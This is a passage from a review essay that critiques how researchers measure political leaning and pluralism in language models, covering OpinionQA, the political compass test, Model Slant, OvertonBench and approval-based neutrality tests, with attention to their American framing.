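Without the training, Llama-2-7B's distance was 0.173 with the best prompt, hardly better than the even spread. The training reduced this to 0.106, and reduced the much larger Llama-3-70B's distance from 0.138 to 0.094. Modular Pluralism scored 0.285 in the same comparison, worse than the even spread. The trained models also did better on the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs, so they had learned more than Pew's style of question. Both surveys cover only the United States. Suh and colleagues say their method would work with any survey that reports answers by group. They want to help pollsters plan surveys, not to give chatbots American opinions.

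OpinionQA has also become training material for experiments on how models acquire a political leaning. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took pairs of groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and kept only the questions on which the two groups' most common answers differ. This left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They reworded the questions and trained three open models on mixtures of the two groups' answers, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Their measure was:

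agreement with group 1 = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gives the first and second group's most common answer. If 70% of the training examples follow the Democrats and the model matches them 85% of the time, it has amplified the imbalance. All the models did this on questions covered in training. Letting the models reason before answering mostly removed the amplification, though they still leaned towards whichever group supplied more examples.

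The experiment is careful, and developers should benefit from its warning that a modest imbalance in training data can become a large one in the model. But its neutral point is a score of 0.5, halfway between Democrats and Republicans on questions chosen because the two parties disagree. The score leaves out independents and the questions on which both parties give the same answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a group's most common answer hides disagreement within the group, which OpinionQA's distance measure was designed to capture.

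### Voters, legislators and justices

Other American measures place models on a scale between the parties. In *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested 43 models, 24 of them from China, Europe or the Middle East. Most of the questions came from a 2024 pilot survey by the American National Election Studies, and one, on abortion, came from Pew. Every model had to answer in an American setting, so that differences between models would not simply reflect different assumptions about the country. Most models leaned left or centre-left.

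A Chinese model's score in this test measures how it handles American issues, not where it would stand on Chinese ones. The categories are unsettled even within the United States. In this study, Peng and colleagues class climate change as one of the less polarized topics, whereas Santurkar and colleagues used it as their standard example of partisan disagreement.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared 43 models with members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and voters. They asked each model to vote on 1,221 bills as a member of Congress, decide 1,749 cases as a justice, and answer 46 questions as a voter. The human voters' answers came from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 people. The researchers then combined the models' responses with the human ones and used standard statistical methods to place models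 and people who responded alike close together.

The results depended heavily on the comparison group. Compared with members of Congress, the models covered nearly the whole range between the two parties on the main partisan dimension. Compared with Supreme Court justices, every model was to the left of the moderate conservatives, such as John Roberts. Compared with voters, every model was on the Democratic side, and a few were further left than the average strong Democrat.

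The three scales may have different midpoints, since members of Congress are not typical Americans, but that would not explain why the order of the models also changed. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models by the votes in Congress and among the most liberal by the voter survey, while Phi 3.5 MoE showed the reverse pattern. Either the models take different positions in different roles, or some of the scores reflect something other than politics, such as how well a model handles a terse description of a bill. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the study, was among the most liberal on both the Congress and Court scales, and its answers also changed a good deal when the researchers reordered the options.

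For the voter scale, Aldahoul and colleagues used the single line that accounts for the most variation in people's answers to the 46 questions. It accounted for 32% of the variation among Americans, leaving about two thirds unexplained, even though American politics supposedly fits such a line better than any other country's.

Their most useful result comes from comparing three model families before and after instruction tuning. Before tuning, the models were mostly near the political centre, and afterwards all three were close to the average strong Democrat. This agrees with what Santurkar and colleagues had found for older OpenAI models.

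Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, attributed more of the models' political views to pre-training. They used a survey in which between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans gave their views on each of 32 Supreme Court cases. In a case about limits on religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic, 77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats agreed with the Court. The researchers asked eight models about the same cases and used Llama3-70B to judge which side the relevant documents in five large training collections took. Most of the models' answers did not correlate significantly with the public's. The answers from two versions of OLMo, the only models known to have been trained on exactly the collection examined, correlated with the views in that collection at 0.57 and 0.63.

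These are correlations over 32 cases, and another model judged the stance of the training text. Comparing the same models before and after tuning gives better evidence about where the leftward shift comes from, though it does not rule out pre-training as the source of many particular opinions. Xu and colleagues also note that BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, did not match the English-language collections, and suggest that its training in other languages may be the reason. They list the American focus of their survey as a limitation, which is hard to remove because many of the questions depend on the United States Constitution.

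### How current models do on Pew's surveys

In 2026, Pew ran its own test of whether AI models could stand in for its panelists. For each panelist it created a "digital twin", a model instructed to answer as that person, and compared the twins' answers with the real ones. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) for the test lists three surveys, conducted between January and April 2026, with 3,398 to 6,700 panelists each. For the January survey, Pew used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) shows that each model came within five points of the public on some questions where the other did not.

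The twins did badly overall. In Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Pew singles out Republicans and Black adults as groups for which they were especially error-prone. Figures from Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) on approval of Donald Trump show the partisan side of this:

| Percentage approving | January, people | January, twins | April, people | April, twins |
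|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 46 | 34 | 46 |
| Democrats and leaners | 6 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Republicans and leaners | 72 | 88 | 69 | 88 |

The twins were nearly right about Democrats but missed a growing minority of Republicans who disapproved of Trump. Outdated knowledge may explain part of the error, since real approval among Republicans had been 84% in early 2025. But the twins were also too uniform on other subjects. They predicted that 98% of Americans believe China gains more than the United States from trade between the two countries, when the real figure was 42%. The near-unanimity that Santurkar and colleagues saw in text-davinci-003 persists several model generations later.

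Researchers disagree about whether this exaggerates or shrinks the differences between groups. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that the twins tend to exaggerate them. On Trump, the real gap between the parties in January was 66 points, while the twins' gap was 81. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, tested 14 models, mostly open ones with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on a 2019 Pew poll about economic inequality (one of the 15 in OpinionQA) and a second American survey. The models preserved differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but shrank or even reversed differences in attitudes to government and inequality. The errors were worst for religion and ethnic origin.

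One of their experiments suggests how both findings could be right. Wang and colleagues gave the models eight real answers from each respondent, along with the demographic profile of a different, randomly chosen respondent. More of the known group differences appeared when they sorted the models' answers by the borrowed profile than when they sorted them by the respondent's true group, so the models were relying more on the demographic label than on the respondent's own answers. This reliance could make the difference between groups too large when the label carries a strong stereotype, such as "Republican" on a question about Trump, and too small when the label suggests little about the question. It could also let a model reproduce the gap between Democrats and Republicans, a common check on such systems, without representing the members of either party well.

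## The political compass test as the scale

Researchers use OpinionQA and the other American surveys to compare models with people who answered the same questions. The political compass test is an online quiz of 62 statements that converts one respondent's answers into a position on an economic axis and a social axis, so researchers can place a model on those axes without survey data from people. Many studies of political bias in language models rely on it.

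### A quiz from outside the United States

The Political Compass, the website behind the quiz, dates the project to 2001. iiab.live's *The Political Compass*, a copy of an encyclopedia entry, says the site does not reveal its owners. It traces the copyright to a company registered in New Zealand and directed by the political journalist Wayne Brittenden, and tentatively places the site itself in the United Kingdom. My Democracy School's *The Political Compass* (2022) also says the project originated in the UK, and credits it to a political journalist and a professor of social history. These sources are weak, but none of them suggests a US origin.

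The test's makers had countries outside the United States in mind from the start. They added the social axis because they thought a single left-right line misdescribed parties and governments. Their examples include France's National Front, whose economic policies have sometimes been to the left of the Socialists', and Singapore, which combines a very free market with authoritarian government. They credit three European-born theorists, Wilhelm Reich, Hans Eysenck and Theodor Adorno. The Political Compass claims that the test suits "all democracies".

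Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, list the statements under six topics:

| Topic | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Country and world | 7 | The enemy of my enemy is my friend. |
| Economy | 14 | The rich are too highly taxed. |
| Personal social values | 18 | All authority should be questioned. |
| Wider society | 12 | The death penalty should be an option for the most serious crimes. |
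| Religion | 5 | Astrology accurately explains many things. |
| Sex | 6 | Sex outside marriage is usually immoral. |

For each statement, the respondent chooses "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Weighted sums of the answers give an economic score and a social score, each between −10 and 10. Negative scores mean left on the economic axis and libertarian on the social axis, while positive scores mean right and authoritarian. The Political Compass explains the two axes on its introductory pages but gives no weights there. Anyone can find out which way an answer counts by changing it and seeing how the position moves, but this doesn't explain why it counts that way.

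The test's makers also chose its zero point, which is not the midpoint of American politics. Batchelder (2003) remarked in a blog post, *Political compass*, that the site had put most of that year's Democratic presidential candidates right of centre. A model that scores zero would therefore be to the left of most of them.

Researchers tend to interpret the political compass test in American terms, although its scale is Western and probably British. Feng and colleagues, who used it to test their partisan models, describe the social axis as running from liberal to conservative, and Röttger and colleagues mark the positions of Joe Biden and Donald Trump on their chart for reference.

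### How a model gets its coordinates

Feng and colleagues gave the quiz to 14 models, some of which could not hold a conversation. Models such as BERT fill in missing words, so the researchers gave them a statement followed by "I ___ with this statement". Among the ten most probable words for the gap, they added up the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "endorse", and separately those of words such as "disagree" and "oppose". They recorded "strongly agree" if the first total was more than 0.3 higher than the second, and "strongly disagree" if it was more than 0.3 lower.

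The researchers gave the statement to models that write text and asked them to respond. A second program then classified each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the statement. The researchers repeated this with ten random seeds, dropped the responses that the program classified with low confidence, and averaged the rest. In a check against human judges, the program correctly classified 97% of the responses that took a clear stance.

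The advantage of this method is that the model never has to pick an option. But the difference between "agree" and "strongly agree" now comes from a threshold the researchers set by trial, and that difference affects the quiz score.

The models were on average 2.97 points from zero on the social axis and 0.87 on the economic axis. Feng and colleagues concluded that models have a stronger bias on social issues, perhaps because people discuss them more on social media. That may be true, but the comparison assumes that a point means the same on both axes. There is no good reason to assume this, because the weights are unexplained and the two scores are based on different numbers of statements.

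They also present the quiz as a test of "timeless ideological issues". Some of its statements fit that description, but others are complaints about bottled water, the mixing of news with entertainment, and the curbing of civil liberties in the name of counter-terrorism. These seem to reflect Western concerns of the early 2000s.

### What happens when models need not choose

Röttger and colleagues found 12 earlier studies that had given the quiz to language models. Ten of them instructed the models to pick one of the four options. All 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5, and seven tested nothing else. Only three checked whether the results held when the wording or order changed. Across the 12 studies, the reported positions for versions of GPT-3.5 in English ranged from about (−7, −5) to about (0, −4), where the first number is the economic score.

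Röttger and colleagues then gave the statements and the four options to ten models without telling them to choose. An answer was valid if it picked exactly one option. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers, and the fourth gave one. Valid answers made up 6.5% to 45.2% of the Llama 2 models' responses, and the highest rate, from a version of Mistral 7B, was only 75.8%.

In a sample of 100 invalid answers, the model argued both sides of the statement in 63 and refused to answer in only 6. Arguing both sides is roughly Overton pluralism, but the quiz can't score it. Adding "you have to pick one" to the prompt removes the behaviour that a researcher studying pluralism would want to measure.

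Adding pressure worked better on some models than others. Röttger and colleagues tried plain instructions, then warnings such as "or I will lose my job", and finally a threat that the user's grandmother would die. GPT-4 still gave almost no valid answers. GPT-3.5 mostly complied, while the Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped giving valid answers when the prompt mentioned bad consequences.

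For the two models that complied best, the researchers compared ten ways of asking for an opinion. When the prompt asked GPT-3.5 how it "perceives" the statements, its position was (−1.5, −1.9). When the prompt told it to "state your opinion", the position was (−3.2, −4.4). The distance between these points is:

√(1.7² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.0

Mistral moved about as far, from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5). Both shifts are larger than the distance between Biden and Trump on the site's chart for the 2020 election.

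The comparison should also raise doubts about the political compass test. If Biden and Trump were less than 3 points apart on axes 20 points long, the test barely registers the division that American readers care about most. A 3-point shift is larger than that gap but covers only 15% of an axis. The answers to individual statements are stronger evidence of instability. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements depending on how the prompt was worded. For example, it agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view".

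In a last experiment, the two models had to write short texts, such as a blog post or a comment for a reporter, and take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 reversed its usual multiple-choice answer on 19 statements and Mistral on 23, always from agreement to disagreement. Röttger and colleagues report that the changes moved the models mostly to the right on the economic axis and towards the libertarian end of the social one. But a model with no political leaning could produce the same pattern if it disagreed more often when it wrote at length. The direction of the shift would then depend on how the test words its statements. Wording also mattered in one of the 12 earlier studies, where GPT-3.5 looked substantially more centrist when the researchers negated the statements.

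### Two replies to the instability finding

Röttger and colleagues ran their tests in January 2024, and later models may be more consistent. Barmettler cites a 2026 study by Sakhawat and colleagues in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variance in results and phrasing explained under 2%. He therefore considers comparisons between models robust, even if their exact positions are not.

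These two findings are hard to reconcile. Variance is in squared units, so a ratio of 90 to 2 implies that models differ from one another about √45 ≈ 6.7 times as much as phrasings do. GPT-3.5's social score moved 2.5 points with the phrasing. If that were typical, the models would have to be spread over about 17 of the axis's 20 points. But Barmettler reports from the same study that 96.3% of models were in the left-libertarian quadrant, which spans only 10 points of that axis. Either the newer models react much less to wording than GPT-3.5 did, or the 2% covers only shifts that a phrasing causes in all models alike, so that a wording that pushed one model left and another right would add almost nothing to it.

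Stable answers would not make the test a good measure of political views. A model could answer the astrology statement the same way under every wording, and its answer would still have little to do with politics.

In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) object to the political compass test mainly because there is little documentation of how its makers developed the statements or whom they tested them on, and because they consider some statements irrelevant and others loaded. As an alternative, they took 27 statements on political leaning from the joint questionnaire of the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, and tested 11 models on both sets of statements.

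Two of the researchers labelled each statement as left or right and as economic or cultural. GPT-4 then wrote a reworded version and a version with the opposite political meaning. The models answered all three versions under ten different introductions, mostly in free text. The score works as follows:

bias towards a side = share of answers agreeing with that side − share disagreeing

total bias = (bias towards the right − bias towards the left) / 2

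Suppose a model agrees with 70% of the left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, and agrees with 20% of the right-wing statements and disagrees with 60%. Its bias towards the left is 0.5 and its bias towards the right is −0.4, so the total is (−0.4 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.45, a moderate lean to the left. A model that agreed with everything would get 1 for each side and a total of 0. This improves on the quiz because a habit of agreeing no longer looks like a political position.

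Instruction-tuned models leaned left on both the quiz and the survey, and no model was clearly on the right. But the quiz exaggerated the bias of several models, including GPT-3.5. That model agreed with the quiz's statement that people who refuse to work should not expect society's support and with the survey's statement that government should do more to provide for everyone. Kendall's tau between the two rankings of models was 0.60 for cultural bias and 0.71 for economic bias, so the quiz and the survey put about 80% and 86% of pairs of models in the same order. Faulborn and colleagues accept that earlier work with the quiz therefore still has some value.

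Their alternative takes its statements from an international survey, but it solves less of the American problem than that suggests, because the case for sorting the statements into two dimensions rests on research about the American public. Two people also chose the labels, deciding for every statement which answer is left and which is right. One statement favours a strong leader who need not bother with parliament, and its "political opposite" favours a leader who answers to parliament. The makers of the quiz would object that this is a question about authority, which left-wing and right-wing governments can answer the same way.

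### Taking the quiz abroad

Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), in *More Human than Human*, used impersonation to interpret ChatGPT's answers politically. Their prompt, which Röttger and colleagues reproduce, told the model to give three choices for each statement: its own, an average Democrat's and an average Republican's. They shuffled the statements and repeated the test 100 times. According to Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, Motoki and colleagues found a consistent bias towards the Democrats in the United States, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva in Brazil and the Labour Party in the United Kingdom.

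A comparison like this does not depend on the quiz's zero point, and it refers to each country's own politics. But ChatGPT generates both sets of answers, its own and those of the simulated supporters. Pew's digital twins greatly overstated Republican support for Trump, and if ChatGPT caricatured the supporters of Lula's opponents in a similar way, its own answers would look closer to those of Lula's supporters. The quiz also uses the same 62 statements in all three countries, and none of them mentions corruption, a central issue in Brazil's 2018 election.

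Translating the quiz can move a model further than rewording it does. Feng and colleagues placed text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, at about (0, −4) in English. Thapa and colleagues (2023) followed their method with a Bangla translation and, according to Röttger and colleagues, placed the same model at about (2, 3). The two positions are 7.3 points apart, more than twice the shift that Röttger and colleagues got by rewording the question. The model may have picked up more authoritarian views from Bangla text, it may have understood the statements less well, or the program that judged its answers may have been less accurate. The quiz can't be used to decide between these explanations because it has no Bangladeshi respondents to compare the model with.

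More recent projects cover many more languages. Helwe and colleagues (2025) built a version of the quiz for 50 countries. According to *Bias Beyond Borders* (Nadeem, Seth and colleagues, 2026), that study found large differences between languages and between countries. Nadeem and colleagues used the same material in 33 languages and report that political responses to the same prompt differ systematically by language.

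The scoring also adds some noise. A classifier assigns each response to one of the four options, and the score is its confidence multiplied by 5 for an ordinary answer or by 10 for a strong one. "Agree" with 95% confidence scores 4.75, while "strongly agree" with 45% confidence scores 4.5, so the score mixes the strength of an opinion with the classifier's certainty. Translation also changes far more words than replacing "view" with "opinion". To attribute a difference to the language, researchers would first have to show that it is larger than the differences rewording causes within one language.

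Nadeem and colleagues go on to correct the differences. They look for directions in a model's internal activations that separate opposing political answers, align the directions found in other languages with the English ones, and push the activations towards a neutral point while the model writes. They test this on two older open models, and their languages include Urdu and Punjabi, both widely spoken in Pakistan. Their measure of success is:

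bias reduction = |score before| − |score after|

A model does better the closer it gets to zero in any language, so the quiz's zero point is the target for every country, with English as the reference for all other languages. Consistency between languages may be a reasonable goal for a company that wants its product to behave the same way everywhere. But it is close to the opposite of distributional pluralism, which would have a model's answers in Urdu match the opinions of some actual population, and there is no reason to expect that population to be at zero.

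### What agreement means in another country

Nadeem and colleagues write that people translated the statements and adapted them culturally. That should prevent clumsy wording, but the statements still cover the same subjects, and an answer can mean something quite different in another country.

"Land shouldn't be a commodity to be bought and sold" is a radical position in the United States. In Ethiopia, the constitution declares land the common property of the state and the people and forbids its sale, so an Ethiopian who agrees with the statement is defending current law, and one who disagrees wants fundamental reform. The economic axis may still be accurate in measuring agreement as support for collective ownership. But it would be a mistake to judge the position by American standards and count a model that agrees in Amharic as far from the mainstream.

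In the United States, the statement "It is important that my child's school instills religious values" touches on an old dispute about religion in public schools. In Pakistan, Islamic studies is compulsory for Muslim pupils, so agreement mostly expresses satisfaction with the existing curriculum. Agreement there probably does little to distinguish one major party's supporters from another's.

The political meaning of agreeing that "controlling inflation is more important than controlling unemployment" depends on the year as much as on the country. Economists associate prioritizing inflation with the right, and the test presumably scores it that way. But in Argentina, where annual inflation passed 200% in 2023, a left-wing voter might well have agreed because rising prices were reducing what wages and pensions could buy.

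Better translation would not help with any of this or add the issues the quiz leaves out. The quiz has no statement about the army's role in politics or the division of revenue among provinces, which matter a great deal in Pakistan, or about caste quotas, which matter in India. It is not even a good guide to American disputes, since it has no statement about guns. Opinions also combine differently from country to country, so the two axes may fit some populations badly even where each statement makes sense.

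### Overton windows drawn on the same map

Azzopardi and Moshfeghi accept the political compass but object to representing a model by a single point on it. They want to know how far a model will move from its default position, and they call this range its political Overton window.

The researchers asked each model to write a short essay on every statement, first without a role and then as each of eight extreme characters, such as an authoritarian of the economic left. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated whether each essay agreed with the statement. In a check on 248 essays, its ratings matched human judgements of agreement or disagreement 90.3% of the time. The researchers used the ratings to work out a set of positions for each model, drew its window from those positions, and reported the window's area as a percentage of the whole map.

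Among the 27 models, Claude 2.1 had the smallest window, at 0.3% of the map, and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the largest, at 67.5%. Newer models often had larger windows than older ones from the same company. Llama 2's covered 1.7% of the map and Llama 4's 50.6%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's covered 23.6% and GPT-5 mini's 62.5%. The newer models' default positions also tended to be further left and more libertarian, with GPT-5 mini's at (−6.2, −6.3). Plotting only the default positions would have made the newer models look more one-sided without showing that their windows were often larger.

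Most models did not produce authoritarian positions, left or right, or positions that combine free markets with personal freedom. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi find this worrying and treat both gaps as evidence of bias, but the two should be judged differently. To fill the whole map, a model would have to endorse the quiz's most authoritarian answers, presumably including the claims that "our race" has many superior qualities and that people with serious inheritable disabilities should not be allowed to reproduce. Few people would call refusing to do so a failure of pluralism. But a model that cannot argue for free markets and personal freedom leaves out a position that is ordinary in many democracies. The area a model covers on the map doesn't distinguish between these gaps and, as the researchers acknowledge, doesn't show which statements the model would not endorse.

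Despite the name, the test is closer to one of steerable pluralism than of Overton pluralism. Overton pluralism concerns the range of views within a single answer, whereas here the model gives one view at a time, in a role the researchers assign. The roles are combinations of the quiz's own axes, and Azzopardi and Moshfeghi rely on the models' knowledge of the quiz for the role-play.

The window is measured without reference to any population's views. Its boundary shows what a model will write, which may be much narrower or wider than what Kenyans or Swedes consider acceptable. The window also cannot include views that the quiz does not ask about. A model that argued equally well for and against Scottish independence, or for a monarchy and for a republic, would not have a larger window as a result.

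## American raters and issues in tests of balance

The political compass test converts a model's answers into coordinates using fixed weights. Tests of balance usually ask people whether the answers seem fair, which is closer to what matters to users. The results depend on who the raters are, which issues they read about and which kinds of unfairness they can report. In the main tests of this kind, Americans judge answers that are largely about American issues.

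### Slant between two parties

In 2025, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, ran a study called Model Slant, in which Americans said whether models' answers favoured Democrats or Republicans. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people compared 24 models head to head, making 180,126 evaluations, or about 18 per person. The comparisons covered 30 topics that were among "the most salient issues in American politics".

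Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that raters saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in the models of seven. This agreement matters because a slant that only Republicans saw might reflect the raters' politics more than the models'. When the models were instructed to be neutral, raters found their answers less biased and of higher quality.

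Even when Democratic and Republican raters agree, they can share an American idea of where the middle is. When researchers asked whether the United States should keep the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba favoured abolition, partly on the grounds that execution is irreversible. Raters saw this answer as left-leaning. In the European Union, where abolition is a condition of membership, the same answer would be weak evidence of which major party a model preferred.

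The two-party question also fails to detect when an answer omits views outside the two parties' positions. An answer on electoral reform could describe the Democratic and Republican positions fairly, never mention proportional representation, and still count as neutral.

Company rankings on this measure go out of date quickly. Harrison reports that raters saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted, with four times the perceived slant of Google's, and xAI's as the second most slanted. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports a later run on models available by late summer 2025, in which xAI's Grok was the most left-leaning.

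A 2026 press investigation covered by The Decoder suggests that the general pattern has continued. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek's V4 Pro in 70% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%.

### Viewpoints instead of parties

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents OvertonBench, a benchmark that measures how many of the viewpoints on a question a single answer represents. The scoring leaves out political parties. The researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States, with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and party, and gave each person three of 60 questions. For each question, participants wrote down their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on at least ten views that other participants had written.

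An algorithm uses the votes to group people who agreed and disagreed with the same statements, and chooses the number of groups that separates them most clearly. Each group counts as one viewpoint, and an answer covers that viewpoint if the group's average rating of the answer is at least 4 ("mostly represented").

The researchers found six viewpoints on gun control. If an answer covered only the view that laws should be stricter (about 61% of participants) and a mixed position (about 5%), it would have a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by its share of participants, which would give this answer 0.66. A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions.

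Finding six viewpoints on an issue that Americans usually describe as two-sided is a good argument against sorting raters by party. But the groups that share a viewpoint can be tiny. The 1,208 participants answered three questions each, an average of about 60 people per question. A viewpoint held by 5% of them might represent three people, so three ratings would determine whether a model "covers" it.

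The eight models, all since replaced by newer ones, averaged 0.39 on the unweighted score and 0.48 on the weighted one. Answers that satisfied only the largest group on each question would have scored 0.524 on the weighted measure, higher than every model except DeepSeek V3. The researchers suggest that ratings within large groups may be noisier, because people who hold the same view do not always agree on whether an answer represents it.

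Fifteen of the questions came from Model Slant, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues could compare perceived slant with viewpoint coverage for seven models. Models that raters had seen as more slanted tended to cover more viewpoints. The correlation between coverage and neutrality was −0.41, which could easily be due to chance with only seven models. OpenAI's o4-mini was the second most slanted model in the earlier study but covered the most viewpoints on these questions. Slant and coverage are still worth distinguishing, because a bland answer can avoid favouring either party while representing hardly anyone's view.

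The other 45 questions, on subjects such as work, religion and family, came from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people and models. PRISM's contributors live in many countries, but only Americans rated the answers, so even answers to questions written abroad were judged against the range of American opinion. The choice of questions also affected the ranking. On the weighted score, o4-mini was the best model on the Model Slant questions and the worst on those from PRISM.

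Poole-Dayan and colleagues describe their scores as "situated measures, not universal truths" and want to include other populations. Other researchers have begun using the benchmark to check training methods. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, for example, uses it as an outside test of models trained to give several perspectives.

Automated rating would still require human raters abroad. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings on the Model Slant questions, and its scores ranked the models much as the human ones did (a rank correlation of 0.88). But Gemini predicted each rating from the person's written view and examples of that person's ratings of other answers. Averaging the person's other seven ratings was nearly as accurate, with an average error of 0.70 points against Gemini's 0.66.

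### The companies' tests and the White House order

AI companies mostly use models as judges. Hall describes studies that Anthropic and OpenAI published under pressure from policymakers and the public. Both companies gave their models political prompts and had a model grade the answers. OpenAI distinguished five kinds of bias, while Anthropic aimed for "even-handedness" and released its code. Poole-Dayan and colleagues quote Meta's goal that Llama 4 should "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue", which assumes there are two sides. Meta also reported that Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3. On OvertonBench, though, Llama 3.3 covered more viewpoints than Llama 4 on both sets of questions.

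Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, say that all three companies' tests consider only the American liberal-conservative divide and that none uses human raters. They also call the methods opaque, which seems too harsh in Anthropic's case, given the published code. Their point about the divide matters more here because these companies offer their models in many countries, so tuning a model on such a test spreads an American idea of balance to users elsewhere.

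Hall objects mainly to companies grading themselves. He adds that models' ratings of political bias often differ from those of real Americans, and he proposes letting "everyday Americans" judge the answers. This would address the conflict of interest, but it would not help users in Kenya or Japan. Hall discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta on unrelated matters.

The federal government provides one incentive to use American categories. In July 2025, the White House issued an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Stray and colleagues say that it requires "ideologically neutral" AI from all government contractors and that companies responded by tuning their models on tests of neutrality. According to Hall, the administration had not yet explained how to define or measure ideological bias, which left companies to choose their own tests.

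The order can't be the only reason for these tests, because Meta announced its goal for Llama 4 in April 2025, three months before the order. Companies also have a commercial reason to care about balance, since users in the Model Slant study said they would be more likely to trust and use models that gave neutral answers.

### Equal approval from both sides of an issue

Stray and colleagues propose a definition of neutrality that does not require political parties or a left-right axis. They argue that the purpose of neutrality is to keep a source of information trusted by people who disagree. An answer should therefore win as much approval as possible from both sides of an issue while keeping the two sides' approval equal.

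Let s₁ and s₂ be the approval scores that the two sides give an answer. The answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer raises one side's approval without lowering the other's. Of the answers on this frontier, the neutral one has the smallest gap:

|s₁ − s₂|

Stray and colleagues call this the point of maximum equal approval. Adding one side's argument to an answer may lower approval on the other side, whereas including more viewpoints can only raise Overton coverage.

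They tested the definition on 20 issues and released the data as PARETO. For each issue, they searched old polls for a question that captured the main disagreement. For guns, they adapted a question that pollsters had asked in 39 surveys between 1993 and 2024. A participant's answer to the question determined their side, so a Republican who wants abortion to be legal is on the same side as most Democrats on that issue.

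The researchers then took ten prompts per issue from Reddit, ranging from strongly in favour to strongly against. Five models answered each prompt in their default manner. GPT-5.4 also wrote an argument for each side and a balanced answer of up to 150 words that gave shortened versions of both arguments at equal length.

Each of the 7,434 participants read one answer on each of four issues and rated it on seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response". This makes 7,434 × 4 × 7 = 208,152 ratings, from 29,736 readings of an answer. The table gives the average approval scores over the 20 issues, where 0 means strong disagreement with that statement and 1 means strong agreement:

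| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

On average, the gap in approval between the two sides is as small for Grok's default answers as for the balanced ones, but Grok's answers are not on the frontier because both sides preferred the balanced answers. When Stray and colleagues compared the answers issue by issue, the balanced answer was the neutral one on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other type was neutral on more than three. Approval of the balanced answer differed between the sides by less than 5% on average. It was also less than 10% below people's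 approval of an argument for their own side.

This is encouraging, but the approval was lukewarm. The researchers point out that every issue had a type of answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. "Agree" counts as 0.75 and "neither agree nor disagree" as 0.5, so a side would reach 0.60 if 40% of its members agreed and the rest were neutral.

Some issues were also more difficult than the averages indicate. On abortion, the conservative side's approval of the balanced answer was 26% lower than its approval of its own argument, and on police funding the liberal side's approval was 14% lower. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to people who object to any inclusion of the other side. One participant rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin".

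The results describe types of answer rather than individual answers. The 29,736 readings were spread over 1,600 answers, or about 19 each. That is too few to find the most equally approved answer to a particular prompt, which the definition requires.

### Where the left-right axis returns

Stray and colleagues still use the American axis in two ways. They recruited a sample that was 45% conservative, 40% liberal and 15% moderate to get enough people on each side of the issues. To summarise the results, they also labelled one side of every issue liberal and the other conservative, as in the table above.

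The researchers defend the labels with a statistical analysis of participants' positions. The liberal-conservative pattern accounts for the most variation, but views on labour unions and the death penalty follow it only weakly. Most participants also gave a mix of liberal and conservative answers to their four questions, which the researchers take as support for defining sides issue by issue.

The mixed answers are weak evidence for this. Imagine someone who has an 80% chance of taking the liberal side on any issue. The probability that this person gives a mixed set of four answers is:

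1 − 0.8⁴ − 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.59

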